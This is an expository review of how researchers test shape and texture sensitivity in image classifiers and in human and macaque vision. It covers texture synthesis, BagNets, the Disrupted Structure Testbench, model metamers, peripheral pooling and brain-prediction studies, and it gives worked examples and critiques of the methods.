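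On this test an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape sensitivity of 0.563 and a texture sensitivity of 0.568, so its strong texture bias had disappeared. A network's shape bias on the conflict images can rise without the network recognizing shape any better. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 22% on those images, while one adversarially trained with the largest perturbations of one type had a shape bias of 74%. On the new images, however, the adversarially trained network had a shape sensitivity of only 0.43 and a texture sensitivity of 0.50, both lower than the ordinary network's. Reducing the numerical precision of a ResNet also raised its shape bias on the conflict images but lowered its accuracy and both of its sensitivities.

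However, the new preference score no longer measures which cue a classifier follows when the two disagree. The earlier hypothetical classifier, with the score 3t + s, would have a sensitivity of 1 for each cue and a preference score of 0.5, yet its answer follows texture in every conflict. ResNet-50's near balance on isolated cues is therefore compatible with its strong preference for texture in mixed images. The shape score also does not separate the whole form from its parts, since the contour drawings contain both. A BagNet with 33-pixel receptive fields, which cannot relate distant parts, still had a shape sensitivity of 0.24.

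Kim and colleagues validated the test by checking whether its results matched their expectations. Four kinds of training that they expected to favour shape raised the preference score significantly, and adversarial training, which they expected to have no effect, left it unchanged. This check assumes that their expectations are right, but the test is meant to measure whether such training makes a network favour shape.

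The results also depend on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with categories that have no single dominant cue, none of the four kinds of training had a significant effect, but adversarial training did. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. With such categories, however, the shape and texture scores come from different objects, so a difference between them may reflect how well a network recognises hourglasses and strawberries as much as how it handles shape and texture. The test also does not show which cue a network would use for a cat, which people can recognise by its outline or its fur.

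## Classifiers on images with matched local statistics

Researchers use matched-statistics images to test whether a classifier's response depends on how an object's parts are arranged. These images keep the local summary statistics of an original image but not its spatial arrangement. Researchers then check whether a network still identifies the object, or whether its internal response changes. Cue-conflict images don't test this, because they only show which cue a classifier follows when shape and texture disagree.

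### How texture synthesis works

The method that Gatys and colleagues introduced in 2015 has four steps:

1. Pass the source image through VGG-19 and record the Gram matrix of each chosen layer.
2. Fill a new image with random noise.
3. Pass the new image through the same network and measure how far its Gram matrices are from the recorded ones.
4. Calculate how each pixel affects that distance, change the pixels to reduce it, and return to step 3 until the distance is small.

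The distance is a weighted sum over layers,

L = Σ_l w_l / (4 N_l² M_l²) · Σ_ij (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)².

G and Ĝ are the Gram matrices of the source and the new image in layer l, N_l is the number of feature maps, M_l is the number of positions in each map, and w_l is the layer's weight. The network's weights stay fixed. Style transfer uses the same kind of term but adds a content term that keeps features in their original positions. Without the content term, different starting noise leads to a different arrangement of features.

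Texture synthesis by matching statistics is older than deep learning. The psychologist Béla Julesz proposed that a set of measurements averaged over an image could define a texture, so that any two images that shared them would look like the same texture. *A parametric texture model based on joint statistics of complex wavelet coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 2000) introduced the best-known version from before neural networks were used for this task. Portilla and Simoncelli passed the image through a steerable pyramid, a fixed bank of linear filters that respond to edges of different sizes and orientations, and chose by hand which statistics of the responses to match. These included correlations between neighbouring responses and between filters of different orientation or size.

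Gatys and colleagues replaced the fixed filters with features that VGG-19 had learned from object recognition, and the hand-picked list of statistics with a single type, the correlation between feature maps. Synthesis failed when they used the same architecture with random weights, so the learned features matter. Their textures looked more natural than Portilla and Simoncelli's, although very regular patterns such as brick walls still came out wrong. Their method also matches far more statistics. With one layer at each of five stages, the Gram matrices that hold the correlations contain about 177,000 distinct entries, more than the 150,528 pixel values of a 224-pixel colour image. Many entries are redundant, and a compressed version with about 10,000 gave textures of similar quality.

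How much of the original arrangement survives depends on the size of the features' receptive fields and the size of the pooling region, the area over which the experimenter averages. Matching deeper layers, whose features have larger receptive fields, keeps larger regions intact, while matching only the first layer produces something close to structureless noise. The effect of the pooling region can be seen in a feature map with the values (1, 0, 2, 0) and a rearranged version, (2, 0, 1, 0). The squares sum to 5 over all four positions in both maps, so matching that sum lets the strong response move anywhere. Summing over each half separately gives 1 and 4 for the original but 4 and 1 for the rearranged map, so the strong response has to stay in the right half. If every position has its own sum, nothing can move. Gatys and colleagues averaged over the whole image, which leaves the arrangement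 of large parts as free as the method allows.

### How well networks classify texturised photographs

The procedure turns a photograph of an object into a "texturised" image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found that VGG-16's accuracy was 90.1% on the original images and 79.4% on the texturised versions (apparently top-5 accuracy, given VGG-16's usual scores). They describe the task as much harder for people but don't report human accuracy.

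Geirhos and colleagues cited this result, along with a 2017 review by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, *Texture and art with deep neural networks*, as evidence that CNNs classify texturised images "perfectly well". That somewhat overstates the result, because VGG-16's error rate doubled, from 9.9% to 20.6%. The loss of spatial arrangement, or some other flaw in the synthetic images, reduced its accuracy.

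The test also favoured VGG-16. The synthesis method matches features of a VGG network, and VGG-16 is a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, so the images preserved much of what VGG-16 computes. Brendel and Bethge note that synthesis does not work with ResNet or DenseNet architectures, for reasons not fully understood at the time. The 79.4% is therefore good evidence about one family of networks from 2014 but can't be extended to CNNs in general.

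### BagNets

A BagNet avoids the problem of generating images because its architecture cannot use the arrangement of distant patches. Brendel and Bethge modelled it on the bag-of-features classifiers that were standard before deep learning. Those classifiers counted how often each small visual pattern in a set appeared in an image and ignored where it appeared, much as a word count ignores word order. The best of these earlier classifiers reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

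Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. The network turns each small patch p into a list of 2,048 features, φ(p), using only the pixels in that patch. A linear classifier then multiplies the features by a list of weights w_c for each category c. The result is the patch's evidence for that category, and the image's score is the average over all P patches:

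s_c = (1/P) Σ_p w_c · φ(p).

Suppose four patches give the evidence (3, 0, 1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1, 0, 1) for "dog". The scores are the averages, 1 and 0.5, and with only these two categories the softmax probability of "cat" is 62%. Rearranging the patches might change the evidence for "cat" to (0, 1, 0, 3), but the average is still 1. Because φ(p) does not depend on where the patch is or what surrounds it, any rearrangement only changes the order of the terms in each sum, which leaves every score and the answer the same.

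The result is only approximate for real images. A BagNet uses overlapping patches, so cutting a photograph into squares and moving them creates new patches across the seams, which can add new evidence. The arrangement within each patch also still matters. For example, the largest BagNet can use the structure of an eye that fits within 33 pixels, including the position of the pupil.

| Patch size in pixels | Share of a 224-pixel image | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | Correlation of its scores with VGG-16's |
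|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 0.2% | 70.0% | 0.70 |
| 17×17 | 0.6% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| 33×33 | 2.2% | 87.6% | 0.88 |

The accuracy for 9-pixel patches comes from Geirhos and colleagues. Their figures for the other two sizes are up to about one percentage point lower than Brendel and Bethge's. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches already matches AlexNet's accuracy.

Because the score is a plain average, the patches that produced an answer are easy to find. The 33-pixel BagNet relied on beaks for flamingos and on the boundary between suit and neck for grooms. For the tench, a large fish, fingers in front of a greenish background were strong evidence, since anglers in the training photographs hold the fish up for the camera. The fingers are a shortcut because they would be missing from a picture of a tench in water, whereas a beak is part of the flamingo and counts as local shape. High BagNet accuracy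 therefore shows that local evidence, whether surface patterns or small parts, is enough for most of ImageNet.

A BagNet can use only local evidence, but an ordinary ResNet-50 might combine local evidence with the overall form, or learn to reach the same answer from either one. Similar accuracy doesn't show whether the ResNet-50 does one of these or uses local evidence alone. The correlation of 0.88 with VGG-16's scores doesn't show this either, since two good classifiers will tend to agree on the same photographs.

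Brendel and Bethge tested whether other networks combine evidence from separate patches independently, as a BagNet does. In a BagNet, if hiding one patch lowers the score by 1 and hiding another lowers it by 2, hiding both lowers it by 3, provided the two are far enough apart. In a network that needs both patches in combination, hiding either one might lower the score by 2, and hiding both might also lower it by 2, because hiding one already breaks the combination. They covered about a quarter of each image with flat squares, first one at a time and then all at once, and correlated the sum of the individual effects with the joint effect. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks such as ResNets and DenseNets.

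They also hid the 100 small squares that a 33-pixel BagNet marked as most important, about 13% of the image. The average probability of the leading category fell to 0.19 in VGG-16, 0.29 in ResNet-50 and 0.39 in ResNet-152. All three networks evidently depended on regions that matter to a BagNet, but the deeper ones were less affected by losing them. The comparison with a bag of features therefore fits VGG-16 well and ResNets less well. Even for VGG-16 it is not exact, because a correlation ignores scale. The correlation would be perfect even if the joint effect were always half the sum of the separate effects.

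### The Disrupted Structure Testbench

*Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Disrupted Structure Testbench (DiST), which uses matched-statistics images to test any network without requiring it to name what an image shows. Wen and colleagues used the Gatys method to synthesise two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs, starting from different random noise. Each trial presents a photograph with its two scrambled versions, and the task is to pick the odd one out, which is always the original. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

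The experimenters determine a network's answer from its final-layer features. For each of the three images, they calculate the average cosine distance to the other two, where cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two images' feature vectors. The image with the largest average counts as the network's answer. Suppose the original is 0.4 from scrambled image A and 0.5 from scrambled image B, and A and B are 0.2 apart. The averages are 0.45 for the original, 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B, so the original is the network's answer.

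Participants saw the three images together for 800 milliseconds and had another 1,200 to press a key. They were asked to pick the image that differed from the other two and got no feedback. A catch trial followed every ten trials. It showed an original, its mirror image and a scrambled image, so the right answer was the scrambled one. This discouraged participants from just looking for the normal photograph. Across 16,800 trials, the 32 participants were correct 85.5% of the time.

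| Model | Training | DiST accuracy | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized-ImageNet labels | 52.6% | 81% |
| ViT-S | Labels | 70.9% | 37.7% |
| ViT-B | Labels | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| ViT-L | Labels | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B | DINO, no labels | 74.9% | Not measured |
| ViT-B | Masked autoencoding, no labels | 93.7% | Not measured |

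Geirhos and colleagues reported the 81% for their Stylized-ImageNet network, which had the best cue-conflict result in the comparison but did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on DiST. Wen and colleagues conclude that a network can resist a change of style without being sensitive to global structure. It may instead rely on small parts that survive the change. Their sensitivity maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, fit this account. For a picture of an owl, a network trained with stylised images responded mainly to an eye.

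The claim that greater shape bias doesn't imply higher DiST accuracy is well supported, since it also holds for vision transformers. ViT-B has twice the shape bias of ResNet-50 and a much lower DiST score. But the result for stylised training is less general than the 52.6% suggests, because that network had trained only on stylised pictures. When Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs plus 100 stylised images per category, its DiST accuracy was 73.3%, slightly above the 69.4% of the standard network. Stylised training evidently doesn't by itself destroy sensitivity to structure, though it adds little.

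A network answers a DiST trial correctly exactly when it places A and B closer to each other than either is to the original. But A and B are two different arrangements, so a network that encoded the position of every part in detail could place all three images far apart and score near chance. A network that only distinguished coherent objects from jumbles would score perfectly, as would one that only distinguished photographs from computer-generated images. DiST therefore measures whether a network groups the scrambled images together, which it might do for several reasons, including sensitivity to global structure.

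### Self-supervised models and the 2025 follow-up

The best network in the table, which scored above the human average, was trained by masked autoencoding (MAE). In MAE, a network receives an image with most of its patches hidden and has to reconstruct them from the rest, without any category labels. Knowing where the head is helps to fill in a missing ear, so this training could plausibly help a network learn global structure. Wen and colleagues tested whether the final layers still contained position information by training a small network to predict each patch's location from its features. This became much harder towards the output of the label-trained ViT but stayed easy in the MAE-trained one.

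*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) ran the same test on many more models, renaming it the Distorted Spatial Relationship Testbench and reusing the human data. Models with MAE training did best, followed by CLIP models. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, did significantly worse than both despite being trained on 142 million images. Architecture mattered less than training. ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, also scored highly after MAE training. An MAE transformer with about 600 million weights did better than a CLIP transformer with 1.8 billion.

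Further training on category labels consistently lowered the scores of models that had started with MAE or CLIP. Li and colleagues infer that classification training rewards local cues and removes global structure from the final layers. This agrees with the BagNet result, since a network that can classify ImageNet images from local features gains little from preserving their positions. It would also explain why MAE's score of 93.7% is weak evidence about classifiers, because that network had not been trained to classify, and such training may remove the property that the test measures.

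Two other findings are harder to interpret. The first layers of transformers trained with labels scored almost 100%, and the scores fell in later layers. Li and colleagues interpret this as the network capturing global structure early and then losing it. They also tried keeping only the strongest activations in some layers, roughly the top fifth to the top third, and setting the rest to zero. This raised the score of one ConvNeXt from 62.1% to 88.1% and of another from 69.8% to 94.6%. It would be surprising if the first layers of a classifier represented the form of whole objects better than people do, or if such a simple filter could produce that representation. Both results would be less surprising if the networks were also detecting some low-level difference between photographs and synthetic images.

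### What a match leaves unmatched

Two images match only in the statistics that the experimenter chose. A Gram matrix contains only products of two features, summed over positions. With a single feature map, the values (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both give a Gram entry of 4, so one strong edge and four weak ones have the same Gram matrix. A classifier that sums the values themselves gets 2 and 4, so it can tell the images apart without using the arrangement of features. For this reason, later synthesis methods match more than these pairwise sums.

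People's sense of texture also goes beyond the Gram matrix. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* tested this on 5,640 pictures that human annotators had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as striped, woven or blotchy. It grouped the pictures by the similarity of their Gram matrices, using features from twelve CNNs in turn. Identifying a picture's human label would take log₂ 47 ≈ 5.55 bits, and the groups gave at most about 2.7 bits, around half. Part of the shortfall could come from the grouping method, but matching Gram matrices is still a weak guarantee that a synthetic image has "the same texture" for a person.

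Researchers also choose how closely to match the statistics. If optimisation stops early, the synthetic image still differs from its source in the statistics that are supposed to match. Wen and colleagues used 100 optimisation steps per image, which took about 55 seconds on their hardware. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), a comparison of CNNs, transformers and people, used 30,000 steps of a different optimiser, a number chosen so that the synthetic textures would resemble the originals without being too similar to them.

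Synthesis can also leave visible traces. Gatys and colleagues found a faint grid over their textures when they used a network similar to AlexNet instead of VGG-19. In DiST, both scrambled images come from the same program and the original comes from a camera, so any trace of the program identifies the odd one out. The catch trials do not remove this problem, because they show one synthetic image with two photographs, and a trace would again identify the odd one out.

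Wen and colleagues unintentionally showed how much a network's DiST accuracy can gain from training on the distinction being tested. They trained a ResNet-50 on 2,000 categories, the usual 1,000 plus a scrambled version of each, and its DiST accuracy rose from 69.4% to 98.6%. They interpret this as learned sensitivity to global structure, and their maps show the network responding to most of the owl instead of one eye. But the training rewarded any feature that separates synthetic images from photographs, and synthesis artefacts would also be spread over the whole owl, so detecting them could produce similar maps. Accuracy on stylised photographs, where shape should help, was 24.9%, compared with 26.1% for the standard network, which hardly supports a broad gain in shape recognition.

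An experimenter could reduce the problem by comparing synthetic images only with other synthetic images, or by building both images in a pair from the same patches. Without these changes, a low DiST score is more informative than a high one. A high score could come from a strong response to either global structure or artefacts. If a network places an intact owl closer to a scrambled owl than the two scrambled owls are to each other, its final features don't respond strongly to either, unless they also separate the two scrambled owls widely.

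### Model metamers

Experimenters don't have to choose which statistics to match if they match everything that a network computes at some stage. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated the equivalent for networks. They started from noise and adjusted the pixels, as in texture synthesis, but their target was every activation at one stage, with its position preserved, instead of a Gram matrix.

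Once a metamer's activations closely match the original's at one stage, they also match at all later stages, because those stages receive the same input. The network therefore gives both images the same label. DiST tests whether a network responds to a difference that people can see, whereas this test measures whether people recognise an image that the network represents in the same way as the original. If a network discarded only the information that people ignore when they name an object, people should recognise all of its metamers.

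Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original image and its activations matched the original's far better, on three measures, than the activations of random image pairs matched each other. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For ten networks with different architectures and training sets, metamers from early stages looked much like the originals, but people recognized metamers from deeper stages less often, and their accuracy was near chance for the last stages. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Self-supervised networks gave similar results.

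Texture bias does not explain why people struggle to recognise these metamers, since metamers of a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet were no easier to recognise than those of the standard versions. A texturised owl still contains eyes and feathers, but a late-stage metamer of an owl may contain neither, so these networks are insensitive to much more than the arrangement of parts. Adversarial training made metamers considerably easier to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognised late-stage metamers of the adversarially trained networks less well than natural images.

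Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, the metamers that people recognised were largely those that other networks recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances, which the task does not require. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion. It confirmed that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but found that images optimised to match several CNNs at once could look natural and recognisable. Matching several networks rules out most images that only one of them treats as equivalent to the original.

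The search method also affects which metamers are found. A vast number of images produce the same response in a network, and an optimiser that starts from noise finds only some of them. Feather and colleagues made the metamers of a standard AlexNet more recognisable by adding a preference for smooth images, though adversarial training made them more recognisable still. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that also left the late-layer responses of standard networks unchanged. Other networks classified these images far more accurately than gradient-based metamers, even though these images were further from the originals. An unrecognisable metamer is therefore firm evidence that at least one image is equivalent to the original for a network but not for people. It does not show what a typical equivalent image looks like.

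A metamer also does not identify the cue a network uses to classify ordinary images. A network might respond to the outline of an owl in every photograph and still produce the same activations for a noise pattern that never occurs outside the laboratory. Passing the test would also prove little because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a model that simply copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers but could not recognise anything.

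## People and visual cortex on images with matched statistics

A network that responds the same way to an intact owl and a scrambled one differs from people only if people can tell the two apart. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, ran the same test on people, networks and measurements of brain activity. People easily picked out the natural image from the scrambled ones, but ImageNet-trained CNNs did not. The regions of human visual cortex that respond selectively to object categories also failed to separate natural images from scrambled ones. On this test, the networks resembled those regions more than they resembled people's behaviour.

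### Finding the natural object among scrambles

Many ways of scrambling an image both destroy its features and move them. If a brain area responds less to a face with shuffled pixels, it could be sensitive to the eyes and mouth themselves or to where they are. Jagadeesh and Gardner separated these possibilities using texture synthesis with two settings. The depth of the CNN layers whose features they matched determines how complex the surviving features are, and the size of the pooling regions limits how far a feature can move.

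Jagadeesh and Gardner asked participants to pick the odd one out when a natural photograph of an object appeared with synthetic images that contained similar complex features in a different arrangement. They also recorded from category-selective brain regions, which respond more to one kind of thing, such as faces, than to others. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. To test whether these regions' responses could support the same task, they built observer models that chose an image in each trial based on a region's responses. The observer models could not identify the natural object. Neither could the CNNs or a model of macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

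An observer model could fail because fMRI is noisy. Jagadeesh and Gardner checked this with categorisation tasks, in which the same observer models did predict human performance, so the recordings held enough signal to separate images of different categories. This doesn't fully exclude noise, because two categories may differ more than a photograph and its scramble do, and a signal strong enough to separate categories could be too weak to separate a photograph from its scramble. But the CNNs failed too, and their activations contain no measurement noise, which makes noise a less likely explanation.

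The networks may not fail on every set of scrambles. In the Disrupted Structure Testbench, which uses almost the same task, an ordinary ResNet-50 did much better than chance, though still worse than people. The two studies differ in their images and in how they turn responses into choices, and either difference could affect the results. People may also have succeeded partly by noticing synthesis artefacts.

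Jagadeesh and Gardner also asked how people can use an arrangement that these regions barely distinguish. They answer that the responses contain the information but give it little weight. Suppose a region produces two numbers for each image: (1, 0) for the natural object, (0, 3) for scramble A and (0, −3) for scramble B. The first number marks natural arrangement, and the second varies for unrelated reasons. The natural object is about 3.2 from each scramble, but the scrambles are 6 apart, so a rule that picks the image furthest on average from the other two will pick A or B. If the rule ignores the second number, the two scrambles become identical and the natural object is 1 away from both, so the rule correctly picks the natural object.

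When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted the fMRI responses differently for each image, the result did become more selective for natural arrangement. They conclude that category-selective cortex provides a set of texture-like features, which later processing can recombine to identify objects, including new kinds of object. The analysis shows that suitable weights exist, but not that the brain uses them. To do so, the brain would have to find the right weights for each image, perhaps before it has recognised the object. In *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh (2022) proposes that attention does this, and argues that it is necessary to turn the texture-like features into a form that supports object perception.

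### Shape and texture in macaques

Recording from single neurons or small groups of neurons in macaques avoids the coarseness of fMRI. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from macaque IT cortex as the animals viewed new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. The neurons responded reliably to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode from their activity. The study then used the recordings in a matching task with a sample image and two alternatives. The neural responses consistently grouped images with the same texture over images with the same shape, to about the same degree as deep networks did. The study's explanation, which resembles Jagadeesh and Gardner's, is that the visual system must carry out further computations, perhaps after IT, to produce people's preference for shape.

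That explanation compares monkeys' neurons with people's behaviour, but monkeys may not behave like people here. Zaidi and Kar (2024, *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*) trained two macaques to choose between pairs of object categories, then tested them on the cue-conflict images from Geirhos and colleagues. When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys chose the right shape 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the category. When the two conflicted, accuracy varied widely and fell to 14% for elephant shapes with chair texture. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the texture must have drawn them to the wrong answer. People overwhelmingly classify these images by shape.

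If macaques themselves often follow texture, a texture-dominated IT cortex is less puzzling, because later processing has less of a difference between IT activity and behaviour to account for. Zaidi and Kar also compared the monkeys' errors on the conflict images with IT activity and found a consistency of 0.36, so the recorded activity explained some of the error pattern but left much of it unexplained. The study used only two animals, so it can't establish how much the species differ, but it does weaken the assumption that macaque recordings can stand in for the human brain in comparisons of shape and texture.

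Earlier areas of the macaque brain respond to more than simple edges and contrast. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* compared responses to synthetic textures that contain lines and contours with responses to noise that has the same mix of coarse and fine detail but almost none of those contours. The difference often affected responses in V2 and V4, but not in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. V4 also seems to respond more strongly to photographs than to synthetic textures with matched statistics. So the arrangement of features does affect responses in parts of the visual cortex, and Jagadeesh and Gardner's result is best read as describing how strongly it affects the overall pattern of response in the regions they tested.

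### Pooling away from the centre of gaze

In peripheral vision, people also lose some information about how features are arranged. Away from the centre of gaze, a letter that is easy to read alone becomes hard to read when other letters surround it, an effect called crowding. Many vision scientists explain crowding by pooling, in which the visual system averages local features over regions that grow with eccentricity, the distance from the centre of gaze, and keeps only the averages. On this account, peripheral vision would discard the positions of features within each region, much as a Gram matrix does over a whole image.

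In 2011, Freeman and Simoncelli turned this idea into a model that generates images. The model computes texture statistics within overlapping regions whose diameter is proportional to their eccentricity, the distance from the centre of gaze. The ratio of diameter to eccentricity is the scale factor. With a scale factor of 0.5, a region 10 degrees from the centre of gaze is 5 degrees wide. The model then synthesises an image with the same statistics as the original in every region. A larger scale factor discards more of the spatial arrangement. The critical scale is the largest scale factor at which people still cannot tell the images apart, so it should indicate how much information the visual system discards.

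Freeman and Simoncelli found a critical scale of about 0.5. This matched both the size of receptive fields in V2 and Bouma's Law, a rule of thumb that objects crowd each other within about half their eccentricity. Some later writers took the result to mean that a person looking at a natural scene would not notice if texture replaced everything in the periphery.

The experiment did not test this, because its participants compared synthetic images with each other and never saw the originals. *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with two samples of white noise that match a photograph's average brightness and contrast. People would struggle to tell the samples apart but would easily tell either one from the photograph.

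Wallis and colleagues ran both comparisons on 20 photographs. Ten were "scene-like", with faces, text, buildings or clear borders between objects, and ten were "texture-like", with large areas of grass, leaves, gravel or fur. Participants saw three images one after another, two of them identical, and picked the odd one, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The estimated critical scales were:

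| Comparison | Scene-like images | Texture-like images |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic with synthetic | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Original with synthetic | 0.22 | 0.36 |

At a scale factor of 0.5, every participant could tell originals from synthetic images. For scene-like images, they could still do so at 0.25, the smallest scale that Wallis and colleagues could generate, so the 0.22 is an extrapolation. If the visual system pools over regions of a fixed size regardless of what they contain, the model has to work for every image, so the hardest image sets the limit. Wallis and colleagues conclude that this limit is at least as small as the receptive fields of V1. Their own model, which used CNN features in place of Freeman and Simoncelli's statistics, also failed to produce convincing versions of the scene-like images.

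The synthesis had matched the statistics of scene-like images less closely, which could have made those images easier to tell apart. Wallis and colleagues therefore excluded the four worst matches, but the difference remained, with critical scales of 0.24 and 0.36. In a further experiment, they replaced one circular patch of a photograph, centred 6 degrees from the centre of gaze, with a texture made by the method of Gatys and colleagues. How visible the change was depended on what the patch had contained as well as its size. They suggest that a model of how scenes look may need to include both local pooling and the way the visual system divides a scene into objects and surfaces.

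*Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, which tests models of earlier visual processing, defends pooling models against part of this criticism. It also found that some images were easier to tell apart than others, but mostly at scales where the model had discarded visible information. A pooling model predicts only when two images become indistinguishable, not how easy they should be to tell apart beyond that point. This is a fair reply to objections based on overall accuracy, but the difference in critical scale that Wallis and colleagues measured for texture statistics remains.

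These results also complicate tests of classifiers. If an experimenter compares only synthetic images to avoid artefacts, both images may lack the structure that would have revealed a difference. A person's score also depends on where the images fall in the visual field. Three pictures placed around a central point test peripheral vision, which loses more of the arrangement within each picture than direct viewing does.

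### Comparing transformers with human judgements of texture

The comparisons so far have mostly involved CNNs. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* compared one CNN, VGG-19, with three transformers: CLIP's image encoder, DINOv2, and iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel of an image. For each photograph of a texture, the study made three synthetic versions that preserved progressively less. The Gatys method kept colour and local structure. Portilla and Simoncelli's method gave greyscale textures. The simplest method, by Victor and Conte, matched only correlations within 2×2-pixel blocks and produced patterns of black and white squares.

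The 51 human participants saw three images for 200 milliseconds, at equal distances from a central cross. All three were greyscale and belonged to the category "braided". Two came from one type, such as the photographs, and the third from another, such as the Portilla and Simoncelli textures. Participants easily picked out the Victor and Conte patterns but often confused the other three types with each other.

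To obtain a comparable measure for the models, the study used information imbalance. It takes each image's nearest neighbour in one representation, A, and finds that neighbour's rank among all the neighbours in another representation, B:

II(A→B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A),

where N is the number of images. If there are 1,000 images and the nearest neighbours in A rank 50th on average in B, the imbalance is 2 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.1. If the two representations are unrelated, the average rank is about 500 and the imbalance is about 1. The study averaged the two directions and reported 1 minus the result, so that high values mean close agreement.

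In each transformer, the photographs and the two richer kinds of synthetic texture agreed closely with one another (about 0.9 or above in CLIP, for example) but much less with the black and white patterns (about 0.35). In VGG-19, agreement was only about 0.1 for every pair of types. The transformers' values correlated strongly with human accuracy, but VGG-19's did not. The transformers also agreed with one another on every type of texture, while VGG-19 came close to them only on photographs, at about 0.5 for textures and 0.75 for objects. The study concludes that architecture, and attention in particular, is probably the main reason for these differences.

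The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Four types of texture give only six pairs, so each correlation with human accuracy is based on six points, and the study used the best-matching layers of each model. It tested only one CNN, and the models also differ in their training. For the transformers, the study averaged each layer's features over all the patches, which discards position. If the VGG-19 features kept their positions, that network's representations of a photograph and its synthetic version would differ greatly just because the same features were in different places, and part of the gap would come from the analysis.

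The result also concerns a different ability from the one Jagadeesh and Gardner tested. Both people and transformers treated a photograph of braids and a synthetic version of it as similar. That is sensible for a braid, where the exact position of each strand hardly matters, but it would be a failure for a face. The human task did not include faces or other objects. A model can therefore closely match people's judgements of texture without being as sensitive as they are to the arrangement of an object's parts.

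### Predicting the brain without using arrangement

Researchers often assess a network as a model of human vision by how well its features predict brain responses. Results on matched-statistics images suggest that a network could do well on this measure using local statistics alone. The clearest early evidence came from texforms, synthetic images that preserve an object's texture and coarse form but not its clear contours. People cannot tell that a texform shows a cat, for instance, but they can often judge whether the original was an animal or an object, and whether it was big or small.

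In people, texforms are enough to evoke the large-scale organisation of object-selective cortex along the whole ventral pathway, the chain of areas leading from V1 towards object recognition. The middle layers of a CNN predict these response patterns well. In *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded from V1 and V4 in macaques. They could decode both animal versus object and big versus small from a few dozen neurons, for texforms as well as the original pictures. These results show that the brain's broad categories do not require a recognisable object, but a texform keeps the rough outline of its source, so the categories may still depend on some form.

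Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, also removed the coarse form. They used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity at the scalp while 57 people viewed 200 photographs of objects, a texture-synthesised version of each, and a version with the background removed. Each person saw every image 20 times for 100 milliseconds, a total of 12,000 presentations per person.

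Loke and colleagues measured how differently EEG electrodes at the back of the head responded to each pair of images, and did the same for the layers of five networks, four CNNs and one vision transformer. They then fitted a weighted combination of the layers to the EEG differences and tested its predictions on people and images left out of the fitting. When people viewed the original photographs, the networks' features for the originals predicted the EEG only marginally better than their features for the texture versions did. All five networks predicted the EEG best when people viewed the texture versions. Loke and colleagues infer that networks predict brain responses largely because brains and networks are both sensitive to texture.

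"Texture" has an unusually narrow meaning in this study because the synthesis matched only the first convolutional layer of VGG-19, whose receptive fields are 3 pixels wide. That layer captures colours and the finest edges but nothing as large as a tuft of fur, and Loke and colleagues note that the resulting images contain no recognisable content. The result is therefore stronger evidence about low-level properties of the photographs than about surface patterns. The images were also shown briefly and in rapid succession, so the EEG may have captured less of any slower processing, which might make more use of spatial arrangement.

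A model can predict a brain region's responses well without capturing arrangement at all. Suppose the region's response to a photograph is t + a, where t depends on local statistics and a on arrangement. Across a set of photographs, t has a variance of 9, a has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A model that computes only t will correlate with the region's response at 3/√10, or about 0.95. But t is identical for a photograph and a scramble with the same statistics, so the model predicts no difference between them. Any difference in the real response comes from a. In ordinary photographs the correlation could be even higher, because arrangement and local statistics tend to go together. For example, images with eyes and fur usually have the eyes in the right place.

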